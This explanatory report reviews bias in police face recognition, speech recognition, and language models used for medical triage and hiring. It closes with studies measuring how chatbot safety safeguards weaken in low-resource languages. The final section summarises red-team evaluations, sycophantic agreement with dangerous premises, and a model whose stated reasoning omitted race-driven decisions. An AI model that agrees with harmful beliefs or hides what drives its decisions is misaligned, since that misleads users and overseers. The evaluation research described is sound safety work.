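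On the other hand, the test database held equal numbers of images from each group, which may exaggerate the ratio of errors between groups. In the arrest statistics that the laboratory used, white men account for 69% of arrests and Black women for 1%. If the 19 million images had the same makeup, they would include about 13 million of white men, more than 400 times as many as in the test, but only about 190,000 of Black women, six times as many. A search for a white man would then have far more chances of error than in the test. This calculation is rough, and the true makeup of the database could change the result.

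### Whom the police search for

A group's share of the false candidates also depends on whose pictures the police submit. The laboratory recalculated its results at a threshold of 0.70 for three hypothetical sets of probe images. The table shows who would appear as the top candidate in searches for people who were not in the database.

| Makeup of the probe images | Searches returning someone | Black women's share of top candidates | White men's share of top candidates |
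|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers from each group | 34% | 37% | 4% |
| Same as the census | 15% | 15% | 16% |
| Same as arrests | 13% | 9% | 29% |

With equal numbers of probe images from each group, 1,000 searches would return a Black woman as the false top candidate about 126 times and a white man about 14 times. With probe images that match the demographic mix of arrests, the same software would return a Black woman about 12 times and a white man about 38 times. The laboratory concluded that the makeup of the probe images can affect fairness more than bias in the algorithm does.

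This conclusion does not rule out the algorithm as a source of the disparity. With the arrest mix, Black women are 1% of the people in the probe images but 9% of the false top candidates. Asian and Black people together are 18% of the people in the probe images but 56% of the false top candidates, partly because they supply two-thirds of the pictures in the test database.

Even software with no bias would expose a group to more errors if police used it on that group more often. In South Wales, officers can photograph someone with a phone and search for the face on the spot, and the person scanned bears the risk of a false match. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026) summarizes figures that the campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained and The Guardian reported. Officers scanned 271 people this way in 2025, and 24% of them were from ethnic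 minorities, compared with 7% of the local population and 11% of people arrested. A member of a minority was therefore about four times as likely as a white resident to be scanned. Measured against arrests, the ratio is about 2.6.

### The threshold that police raised and then lowered

Police chiefs learned of the database software's bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. According to internal documents cited in Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, then ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the decision the following month because forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a possible match had dropped from 56% to 14%. The change "had a significant negative impact on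 operational effectiveness", according to one document.

A possible match is only a lead, but a crime may go unsolved if the software discards the right person, so the forces had reason to worry. The fall from 56% to 14% does not measure how many useful leads they lost, because it counts right and wrong candidates together. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.85 lowered the rate of correct matches by only 2.4 percentage points and nearly eliminated false positives. If the same had happened in real searches, most of the missing leads would have pointed to the wrong people. But blurred pictures tend to lower the scores of correct matches too, so the police may have lost many genuine identifications.

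To find out, someone would have to run a sample of searches at both settings and count the confirmed identifications. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* offers a hint. Only about 2% of the 3,813 searches that Police Scotland ran on the same database in 2023–24 gave a positive match. If English forces had a similar success rate, most of their possible matches were wrong even at the higher threshold. Differences in how forces count a match could explain part of the gap.

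Ministers first learned of the bias in October 2024, according to Parallel Parliament's *Police*, a page of parliamentary answers. The laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025, and the Home Office published an updated version that December. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, had learned of the problem only the week before. Its deputy commissioner called this disappointing, given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and police, in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

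The Home Office replied that the software makes no decisions. A trained operator examines the candidates, an investigating officer checks any match the operator confirms, and the officer must find other evidence before acting. The ministry also said that it had bought a replacement algorithm and asked the police inspectorate to investigate, and that police had reissued their training and guidance. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, whose members oversee local forces, said that it knew of no individual whom the bias had harmed, but attributed this more to luck than to design.

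The Home Office described the problem as arising "in a limited set of circumstances". It has refused to disclose the current threshold, but it says in its summary that, at the setting police use, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, correct matches reach 99% only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, which suggests that police use a threshold in this range, where the differences in false positives are large.

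### Replacement and live systems

The replacement comes from the company Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tested it with the same volunteers and photographs. Idemia's scores use a different scale. The highest score for a wrong person was 3,051 and the lowest for the right person was 3,981, so any threshold between them gave perfect results for every group.

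Outside that range, some differences returned. At a threshold where 2% of all searches gave a false positive, the rate was 3.8% for Black women and 1.1% for white women, though the laboratory found no statistically significant differences between groups at that setting. The old software's rates were 9.9% for Black women and 0.1% for white women when its overall rate was 2.7%, so the new algorithm seems much more even at a comparable overall error rate. However, the volunteers' good photographs may have made the clean separation possible. Worse pictures could lower the scores for the right person, and a bigger database could contain closer lookalikes.

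The benefit also depends on police using a suitable threshold. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked the Home Secretary in a March letter, *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), whether forces outside a pilot were still using the old algorithm. It also asked whether police had to keep the new one at settings without significant bias, and how many people they had arrested after a false match.

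Live face recognition uses cameras to scan people in the street and compare them with a watchlist, which is much smaller than the national database. In the test of Corsight's live system, volunteers walked past cameras during five real police operations in London. At a threshold of 55, which police have used, and with 18,000 people on the watchlist, the system recognized 89% of the volunteers who were on the list. It gave a false alert for about one in 5,700 passes by people who were not on it. With 1,800 people on the watchlist, the estimated rate was one in 57,000.

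The laboratory found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at a threshold of 55. It used a watchlist of 180,000 to make errors easier to see, but only three volunteers set off false alerts: an Asian man, a Black man and a Black woman. Three people are too few to establish a disparity or rule one out. At a threshold of 50, the differences in false alerts were significant. With 18,000 people on the watchlist, the worst-affected group's false alert rate exceeded one in 1,000, the limit that police guidance suggests for most operations.

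The laboratory can call a system equitable when the differences between groups are not statistically significant. A small test is less likely to detect a real difference, so a system can pass it even if it would fail a larger one. The laboratory recognizes that fewer than 401 volunteers would have weakened its tests.

Live systems make few errors per face scanned in use. POST reports that 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 live alerts in 2024–25 were correct. The ten false alerts were about 0.0003% of the faces scanned, or 0.5% of the alerts. The first percentage is a passer-by's risk of a false alert, and the second is the chance that an alert is wrong. Neither shows whether the risk was equal across groups. POST also cites a finding that live systems make more errors outside test conditions, for reasons that include crowds and partly hidden faces. The ICO's *Why data protection lies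 at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that Essex Police paused its live system over possible risks of inaccuracy and bias.

### Inspection findings in 2026

The November 2026 report by the inspectorate, HMICFRS, offers the best evidence so far on the human checks that the Home Office relied on and the laboratory did not test. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarizes The Guardian's account, reports that some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence, and some did not look for enough supporting evidence before acting. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the software and took inappropriate action. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

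These findings weaken the Home Office's defense, but they don't show how often the checks fail. To measure that, inspectors would need to know how many false candidates officers reviewed and how many they wrongly pursued, broken down by ethnic group. Police records may not allow this, because forces do not always log their searches. Officers had also submitted pictures with several faces, as well as blurred pictures, which the laboratory had left out of its test. Forces had kept custody photographs that they should have deleted, so people who should no longer be in the database are still at risk of a false match.

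UK police made 291,341 of these searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to inspectors' figures reported by CaraComp. The rate was 56% before the brief threshold increase in 2024, so it seems unlikely that a similarly strict threshold was in force for most of the year to March 2026, unless the two figures count different things. A week before the inspection report came out, the government promised new legal safeguards and an independent watchdog in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

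### Speech recognition

Speech recognition can also fail some groups more often than others. Researchers usually measure its mistakes with the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words actually spoken

*Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's system did best, with rates of 27% and 15%, and Apple's did worst, with 45% and 23%. Both systems had nearly twice the error rate for Black speakers as for white speakers, but the difference was 12 percentage points for Microsoft and 22 for Apple. A more accurate system could therefore help Black speakers considerably even if the ratio between the two groups' error rates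 stayed the same.

The averages understate how often a transcript was useless. Koenecke and colleagues found error rates above 50% in 23% of audio clips from Black speakers and 1.6% of clips from white speakers, a ratio of about 14. A moderate gap in average accuracy can lead to a very large gap in complete failures because one group's error rates are much closer to the point where a transcript stops making sense.

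To find the cause, the researchers compared clips in which Black and white speakers said identical phrases. The gap was just as large, so differences in grammar or vocabulary could not explain it. The likely source was the part of each system that links sounds to words, which was probably trained on too little speech from Black Americans.

A count of wrong words does not measure the harm they do. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) examined whole phrases that OpenAI's Whisper system invented when transcribing recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Invented phrases appeared in 1.7% of transcripts for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others. About 38% of these phrases were harmful, for example because they added violence or false claims about a person. One such phrase in an otherwise accurate transcript could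 mislead a doctor or a court.

More recent systems still show gaps. In the 2026 pruning test by Kolluri and colleagues, the full-sized version of the largest speech recognizer had an error rate 1.3 times as high for Black speakers as for white speakers. The ratio was 1.8 in the 2020 study, but the two studies used different speakers and recordings, so the gap has not necessarily narrowed.

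## Language models given the same case with a different person

Koenecke and colleagues compared Black and white speakers saying identical phrases, but the voices and recordings still differed. Researchers can control more when they test language models with text. In an identity-swap test, they give a model the same description of a patient or job applicant several times, changing only the words that show which group the person belongs to.

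### How the test works

Suppose a researcher describes a 45-year-old with chest pain and asks a model whether the patient needs a scan. The researcher then submits the case again with one change, such as "a 45-year-old Black patient". Over many cases,

effect of the label = share of scans recommended with the label − share recommended without it

In a swap test, the symptoms stay the same and only the patient's demographic label changes, so a gap between the model's answers must come from either the label or chance. Hospital records can't isolate the label's effect, because groups of real patients also differ in age, illness and income. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so researchers ask it many times or use a setting that makes it choose its most probable answer.

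The test measures how a model responds to the mention of a group, not how well it works for that group. Suppose a disease causes different symptoms in majority and minority patients, and a model has learned only the majority's symptoms. Changing the patient's stated group in a case with those symptoms might not change the model's answer, yet the model would miss the disease in real minority patients.

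### Emergency cases and mental health referrals

In 2025, a team led by Mahmud Omar of Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, published one of the biggest medical tests of this kind. The team gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions (Tzortzatou Nanopoulou, 2026, *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*). The models gave more than 1.7 million answers. According to *Same child, different risk* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the models directed patients labeled as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care or invasive procedures more often, in ways that clinical reasoning did not support.

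According to a summary in *Evaluating anti-LGBTQIA+ medical bias in large language models* (Chang, Srivathsa and colleagues, 2025), the models recommended mental health interventions for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times as often as was clinically appropriate. This ratio compares the models' recommendations with appropriate care, not with their recommendations for other patients. Suppose doctors would refer 10% of patients, and a model refers 40% of unlabeled patients and 60% of gay patients. The model then refers gay patients six times as often as it should, but only one and a half times as often as unlabeled patients. Most of the excess in this example comes from over-referring everyone.

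OpenAI's newer model, GPT-5, did no better. In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) tested it on 500 emergency cases. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, it recommended mental health screening in 100% of cases, while the older GPT-4o did so in 41–73% of cases for comparable groups. Part of that rise could be because GPT-5 recommends screening more often for everyone. But the study also included an unlabeled version of each case, and GPT-5's recommendations still varied by group.

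Two other tests by overlapping teams used nearly the same design and got opposite results. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 100 cases of digestive complaints, each in 34 versions. The models were more likely to recommend a mental health referral for Black transgender women than for unlabeled patients, with an odds ratio of 1.50. If they referred 20% of unlabeled patients, for example, they would refer about 27% of Black transgender women. The odds ratio was 1.63 for unhoused Black patients and 1.49 for patients with low incomes, so poverty affected referrals about as much as gender identity did.

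*Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 100 cases of dizziness. The models recommended mental health referral 12.2 percentage points less often for Black transgender women than for unlabeled patients, and 7.7 points less often for homeless patients. The gaps were largest when the diagnosis was unclear and shrank when the case contained better diagnostic information. The claim that language models send transgender patients to psychiatrists too readily may therefore hold only for some complaints and some models.

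### Which differences would hurt a patient

A mental health referral might help a dizzy patient whose panic attacks nobody had noticed. It might harm a patient with bowel disease if a doctor then blames the pain on anxiety and stops looking for other causes. Extra scans can find a tumor or lead to needless treatment. A difference in recommendations between two labels doesn't show whether either patient would be helped or harmed, so researchers also need a judgment about what care the patient should receive. Some patterns are easier to interpret. GPT-5 assigned several marginalized groups higher urgency but less advanced testing, and it is hard to see why a patient who needs faster care should get fewer tests for the same symptoms.

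Giving the same answer regardless of identity can also be wrong, because identity sometimes changes the right medical advice. Chang and colleagues worked with specialists in LGBTQIA+ health to write 38 prompts, most of them in pairs with and without an identity term. In some pairs, the identity should make no difference. For example, lesbian women need cervical screening just as other women do, although doctors have sometimes assumed otherwise. In other pairs, it should matter. The evidence for one preventive antibiotic comes from gay and bisexual men and transgender women, so a model should consider identity when a bisexual man asks about preventing infection after sex without a condom.

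Medically trained reviewers judged the answers of four models. Depending on the model, they found 43–62% of answers inappropriate when the prompt mentioned an LGBTQIA+ identity and 47–65% when it did not. By this count, LGBTQIA+ patients were no worse off, and the most common fault was inaccuracy, which affected everyone. However, the reviewers noticed more severe bias in answers to the LGBTQIA+ prompts, and the count does not measure severity. With only 38 prompts, the test could also have missed a moderate difference in the rates.

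*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested three Chinese models, Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan, on 19 teaching cases for which experts had ranked the likely diagnoses. The study varied the patient's sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance. Changing the patient from Han, China's majority group, to an ethnic minority significantly moved the correct diagnosis up or down the models' lists in 7 of the 19 cases, but the shifts did not consistently favor either group.

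Referrals showed a clearer pattern. The models more often recommended sending minority patients to another hospital, and did the same for poor or uninsured patients. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a possible refusal to treat. A referral can also get someone to a better hospital, but refusal is a plausible explanation because uninsured patients received more referrals too.

Bias is even harder to define when groups differ in their average risk. Wang and colleagues asked seven models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, which of two ten-year-olds was more likely to become obese. The prompts compared groups directly, rather than swapping the identity in a single case, and stated that all other conditions were equal. Most models still named the Black or Hispanic child over the white child on most topics. Obesity is more common among Black and Hispanic children in the United States,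 partly because of poverty and access to food. A model that repeats this pattern is right about the population, but its answer doesn't hold those circumstances equal as the prompt required, and it may lead a parent to think the risk comes from race itself.

### Hiring and the reversal of bias

Economists developed the identity swap for résumés before anyone used it on language models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes two American experiments that provide a human baseline. In 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan reported that employers in Boston and Chicago called back applicants with distinctively white names 50% more often than applicants with distinctively Black names, a difference of 3.2 percentage points. A later experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points between applicants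 to the same employer.

Some early tests of language models found a similar preference. In 2024, Wilson and Caliskan tested three embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can rank résumés by similarity to a job description. The models tended to favor white-associated names. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports that they favored women's names in only 11.1% of cases.

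Gao and colleagues tested whether this still held. They gave 14 chat models 24,024 pairs of applicants for real American job postings and asked for a "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. The applicants in each pair differed only in whether their name was distinctively Black or white. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, gave the applicant with the white name a "yes" 2.12 percentage points more often. Of the 13 models released in 2024 or later, nine significantly favored Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine results were weak enough that they could be due to chance, given how many models were tested.

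These averages hide inconsistent decisions. Llama-3.1-8B, which had the largest gap in favor of Black names, gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. The size of the gap implies that the model favored the Black-named applicant in about 2,180 of those pairs and the white-named applicant in about 1,460, despite its average bias against white names. A model with an average gap of zero could still treat the two applicants in a pair differently.

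*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found larger reversals. Every prompt told the model to screen a résumé and included an instruction against bias. When the prompts were short, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero. When they included details that a real employer might add, such as the company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page, the gaps grew to as much as 12 percentage points and always favored Black over white candidates and women over men. The table shows the racial gap for three leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

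| Prompt | Gap in favor of Black candidates |
|---|---|
| Short prompt, yes or no | Near zero |
| Description of Meta added, yes or no | 6–9 points |
| Description of Meta added, reasoning before the answer | None measurable |
| Same, but accept only the top 10% of candidates | The gap returns |

An employer who tested only the first or third prompt would conclude that the model was fair. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's statements about welcoming people from all backgrounds had caused the gap, but when they removed the statements, the gap stayed about the same size. The models' written reasoning didn't explain it either. In 63 cases, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's race or gender changed, but its reasoning never mentioned either.

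Removing names does not necessarily remove bias. When Karvonen and Marks replaced names with membership of a college alumni network, models favored graduates of Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, over graduates of Georgetown and Emory. The colleges could also differ in prestige, so the researchers looked for the cause inside the models.

A model represents each piece of text internally as a long list of numbers, v. Karvonen and Marks averaged these lists for texts about Black people and for texts about white people, and used the difference between the averages to find a direction, u, that tracks race. They then moved every list to the midpoint, b, between the two groups along that direction:

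new v = v − (v · u − b) × u

Here v · u measures how far the list lies along the race direction. The change brought the gaps, including those between colleges, below 2.5 points in all the open models tested. The direction came from unrelated texts with explicit racial cues, so this is good evidence that the models had inferred race from the college. Most models performed only slightly worse after the change, although one lost 3.7 points on a general knowledge test.

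### Why the direction changes

Training is one likely cause of the reversal. Developers first train a language model to predict human text, which contains its writers' prejudices, and later reward it for answers that people prefer. Gao and colleagues suggest that this second stage at first overcorrected the bias and then became more precise. OpenAI's models fit that account. Their gap went from 2.12 points in favor of white names in GPT-3.5 to 0.61 in favor of Black names in GPT-4o-mini, then to almost nothing in GPT-5.4-mini. But nobody compared the same model before and after the second stage, and the account depends on a single model from 2023. Model size may matter too. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B showed no significant racial gap, although it came out only four months after the much smaller Llama that favored Black names most.

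Anti-bias instructions cannot fully explain why models favored Black names. Gao and colleagues' prompt had no such instructions, and most newer models still favored Black names, though by less than in Karvonen and Marks's experiments.

The direction of gender bias can also depend on what a model is asked to do. Most of the newer models that Gao and colleagues tested were more likely to select women for interviews. But when Keita and colleagues asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, every model gave the male version a higher salary, by 1% to 2.8% on average. This held whether the prompt described the model as an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. Racial differences were less consistent. A company that used one model for both tasks could therefore favor women when choosing candidates and men when setting pay.

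However, Keita and colleagues changed the adjectives as well as the name, using words such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women because people often describe them that way. When both versions had the same adjectives, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Much of the original gap therefore came from the adjectives. Names pose a similar problem because they can suggest social class as well as race.

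For hiring, the evidence no longer supports a general claim that language models disadvantage Black applicants. Some models disadvantage them, some favor them, and some do neither, depending on the prompt. The bias in the newer results does not make up for the bias in the older ones, because the white man whom one employer's model rejects is not the person who benefited from another's. Gao and colleagues consider a preference in either direction a failure of equal treatment.

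### Judgments of African American English

The reversal largely disappears when a person's way of writing signals race. Hofmann and colleagues showed in 2024 that language models associated African American English with more negative traits than standard American English. They adapted a method from linguistics in which listeners judge recordings of speakers in different dialects. The models read tweets in one dialect or the other, with no mention of race, and supplied traits for the writer. Models also suggested less prestigious jobs for writers of African American English. Increasing model size and training on human feedback did little to reduce this prejudice and sometimes made it worse.

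More recent tests have found the same pattern. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) covers 19 models from nine organizations in the United States, Europe and China. All 19 rated texts in African American English lower for professional tone and for how educated the writer seemed, and every gap was statistically significant. All 19 also rated the writers as less hireable, and 14 of those gaps were significant. Eighteen rated the texts as more toxic, which could lead a safety filter to block harmless posts. The pattern was much less uniform when names, rather than dialect, signaled race.

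The intelligence ratings are harder to defend than the scores for professional tone. Sixteen of the 19 models rated writers of African American English as less intelligent, and the difference was significant for 11 of them. But the dialect has consistent grammatical rules, and using it is not evidence of low intelligence. A lower score for professional tone could partly reflect where people usually write in the dialect, and a recruiter might reasonably call a tweet in any dialect informal.

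Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, used 2,019 tweets in African American English and versions of them that paid workers had rewritten in standard English. Three models from 2024 rated each text from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence and politeness. The researchers measured the gap as an effect size:

effect size = average difference within a pair / standard deviation of those differences

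By convention, an effect size of 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. When the models read each text separately, most gaps were small or moderate, though the gap for how articulate the writer seemed was 0.59 to 0.69 in favor of standard English. When they read the two versions side by side, most gaps grew, and DeepSeek-V3's effect sizes rose by an average of 52%. The increase was less consistent in other versions of Llama. Employers often want candidates ranked, so testing one text at a time may understate the problem. The paid workers may have tidied the tweets while rewriting them, in which case some of the gap reflects polish rather than dialect.

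The contrast with hiring may arise because developers have trained models to avoid discrimination when race is obvious, but the models don't treat dialect as a sign of race. If so, naming the dialect in the prompt should have made the models more careful, but in Kondapally and colleagues' side-by-side comparisons it made two of the three more biased. The researchers also trained Llama to give each tweet in African American English the score it had given the standard version. This narrowed the gap for about half the traits and widened it for others, including intelligence.

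### From a model's answer to a real decision

The patients and applicants in these tests are mostly invented. ChatGPT wrote the digestive cases that Levartovsky and colleagues used, and another language model may respond differently to a real doctor's hurried notes. Karvonen and Marks used only information technology résumés and left out detailed job descriptions. More detail could reduce a gap, as it did in the dizziness cases, or create one, as the company descriptions did.

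The labels are often unrealistic too. Chang and colleagues point out that many tests introduce the patient with a phrase such as "a lesbian patient", whereas doctors usually put this at the start of their notes only if it matters. Language models can give too much weight to whatever comes first, so these tests may exaggerate the effect a label would have in a real record. However, the experiments with colleges and dialect show that treatment can be unequal even without a label.

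In practice, a person usually sees the model's answer and then makes the decision. A doctor might ignore a pointless psychiatric referral, or accept it because it matches a prejudice the doctor already holds. None of these tests included a doctor or recruiter who could accept or reject the model's answer, and none followed a patient's health or an applicant's career. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* describes plans to try models in hospitals and measure their effects.

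Court cases may provide some of the missing evidence on hiring. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face class-action claims that its screening software discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. Almost every Fortune 500 company uses that software, according to Gao and colleagues, so a bias in it could affect the same applicant at many employers.

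## Whether chatbot safeguards protect speakers of every language and dialect

Identity-swap tests show how a model treats people who ask for ordinary help. Developers build safeguards for requests that chatbots should decline, such as a question about how to poison someone. A safeguard that works in English may fail in Yoruba, and a filter meant to stop abuse may also block harmless messages because of their dialect.

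### How a model learns to refuse

After its first stage of training, a language model will continue almost any text, however dangerous. So in the second stage, developers include examples of dangerous requests paired with refusals or safer advice. Many also add a separate filter that checks what users write and what the model replies.

Most chatbot safety work is done in English. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, reports in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that developers rarely do safety training in other languages, and when they do, they use only a few languages with plenty of available text. Most safety tests cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages.

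Developers therefore rely on refusals carrying over from English to other languages. Refusals often do carry over, because a multilingual model represents similar meanings in similar ways across languages. But a model has seen little text in a low-resource language, so it may not connect a request in that language with the refusals it learned in English. Such a language can still have tens of millions of speakers, as Hausa does.

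Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, reviewed 50 papers selected from about 1,500. The studies repeatedly found weaker safeguards in low-resource languages, and most attributed this to uneven coverage in the first stage of training. Deng and colleagues, in one of the studies, found that users of low-resource languages were about three times as likely to encounter harmful content. Inuwa-Dutse, in another, found that an OpenAI model answering in Hausa described toxic local products as safe for people, which could hurt users who weren't trying to misuse the model.

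The review also found that African languages have especially few safety tests, and that most multilingual tests are translations from English, which can miss local dangers. It covered only papers written in English, and researchers may be more likely to publish when they find a gap than when they don't.

### Agreement with dangerous premises

Some users state a harmful belief and invite the chatbot to agree, without asking for anything forbidden. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, tested how six openly available models respond to such users in 38 languages. They covered 33 topics, from technology and entertainment to drug use and illegal activities, with 150 prompts per topic in each language.

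The models did not write replies. For each prompt, the researchers supplied one reply that agreed with the user and one that refused or disagreed, then measured which the model found more probable:

score of a reply = average of log P(each token, given the prompt and the tokens before it)

A token is a word or a piece of one. The researchers counted the model as agreeing if the agreeing reply scored higher. This avoids judging garbled text in languages that a model writes badly. The table shows how often each model agreed. The last column covers five languages, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese, that are almost absent from the data developers use to train models to follow instructions.

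| Model | 19 high-resource languages | 14 low-resource languages | 5 least-covered languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

Dangerous topics got no extra protection. Agreement rose by 12.5 to 40.9 percentage points on dangerous topics between the first and last columns, compared with 10.2 to 34.6 points on neutral ones.

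A model that didn't understand the language would choose the agreeing reply about half the time, so the rates of 55% to 57% may reflect confusion more than a tendency to agree. Confusion is still a failure, but the remedy would be to teach the model the language. Several models agreed more than 70% of the time on dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao, which is harder to explain as random choice. Even so, a difference in how naturally the two replies read in translation could have skewed the results.

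Sarvam-M and Gemma show that developers can close the gap for some languages. Both models have training and vocabularies suited to Indian languages, and the low-resource group includes Hindi, Tamil and Urdu. Their agreement rates in that group were within a point of their rates in high-resource languages, but the rates rose sharply in the least-covered languages.

Shah and colleagues attribute part of the problem to how models split text. They argue that when a model splits words into more pieces, it captures their meaning less well and is less likely to refuse. Their evidence is a correlation, and they measure splitting by counting the pieces between spaces. This exaggerates how finely models split Khmer, Lao and Burmese, which don't put a space after every word.

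### How large the gap is in other tests

In 2023, Yong and colleagues reported that GPT-4's safeguards failed for 79% of harmful requests in low-resource languages and for less than 15% in high-resource ones. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, found a much smaller gap in Llama 3.1 8B. The model gave no unsafe answers to 75 harmful requests in English, but 35 unsafe answers to 375 requests (9.3%) in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Gaikwad suggests that developers fixed many problems in the meantime. But the two tests used different models and requests, so they can't show how much the gap has shrunk.

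The 375 requests were the same 75 in five languages, so they provide less evidence than 375 separate requests would. Another AI model labeled the answers, and no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba answers it marked unsafe.

In *LSR*, Faruna (2026) reports a larger gap for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which refused about 90% of harmful requests in English and between 35% and 55% in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Igala. The true gap is probably smaller, because the English requests were blunter than the others and the scoring looked for English refusal phrases, so it could have counted a refusal in Yoruba as compliance. The test also had only 14 requests per language.

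Some commercial models, however, are least safe in English. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, sent 315 harmful requests to GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models in ten languages, ten times each. Of the 61 set-ups they tested, 22 gave more unsafe answers in English than in any other language, including all 16 Grok set-ups and all four DeepSeek ones. GPT and Claude models were generally less safe outside English.

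The 61 set-ups were 16 models run at several randomness settings, so the 22 are not independent examples. But the reversal was large in Grok, which gave unsafe answers 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Misunderstanding does not explain this, because only 2.2% of Grok's answers suggested that it had failed to understand. The choice of chatbot can matter more than the choice of language, since the GPT set-ups had overall failure rates of only 4.2% to 6.6%.

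Zhang and colleagues also separated several possible sources of failure. In their statistical model, a safe answer becomes more likely as this quantity rises:

(model's general safety + its adjustment for the language) − (request's difficulty in English + language's difficulty + extra difficulty of that request in that language)

The last term identifies requests that are unexpectedly hard in one language. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the term's variation, although a few severe mistranslations produced extreme values. Requests about physical harms, such as theft and weapons, were more likely to be much harder than expected in a particular language.

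### Joint tests by government institutes

Government institutes have tested safeguards together through a network founded in 2024. Its members are in Africa, Asia, Australia, Europe and North America (UK AI Security Institute, 2026). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 exercise that tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. Human reviewers made the final decision on whether an answer was acceptable.

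On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Every language came within roughly 10% to 15% of the English results. The safeguards were weakest against attempts to get around them, when acceptable answers fell to about 50% in Japanese, Korean and Swahili for at least one model. Japanese and Korean have plenty of text, so a shortage of text cannot be the whole explanation. On privacy, answers in English were worse than those in some other languages. In Swahili, the two models' results differed by up to 31 percentage points.

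The joint test also cast doubt on using an AI model to judge the answers, as most large studies do, including Zhang and colleagues'. The AI judge disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. It often accepted answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. Zhang and colleagues' judge agreed more often with human reviewers, on at least 93% of a sample of 300 answers, but those reviewers read most of the languages through Google Translate.

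A later joint exercise tested AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks such as reading files or sending messages. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, gave two agents tasks involving fraud or sensitive information in nine languages. One agent passed only about 46% of the tasks, and the other about 23%. The overall pass rate was slightly higher in English, but only one agent did better in English, and the researchers found no consistent pattern by language.

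These pass rates measure competence as well as safety, because an agent also failed if it could not complete a harmless task. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Costa-jussà, 2026) found that seven agents scored 8.8 to 18.4 points lower on ordinary tasks in other languages than in English, and that larger models did not close the gap. An agent may therefore fail more safety tests in Telugu only because it is worse at completing tasks in that language.

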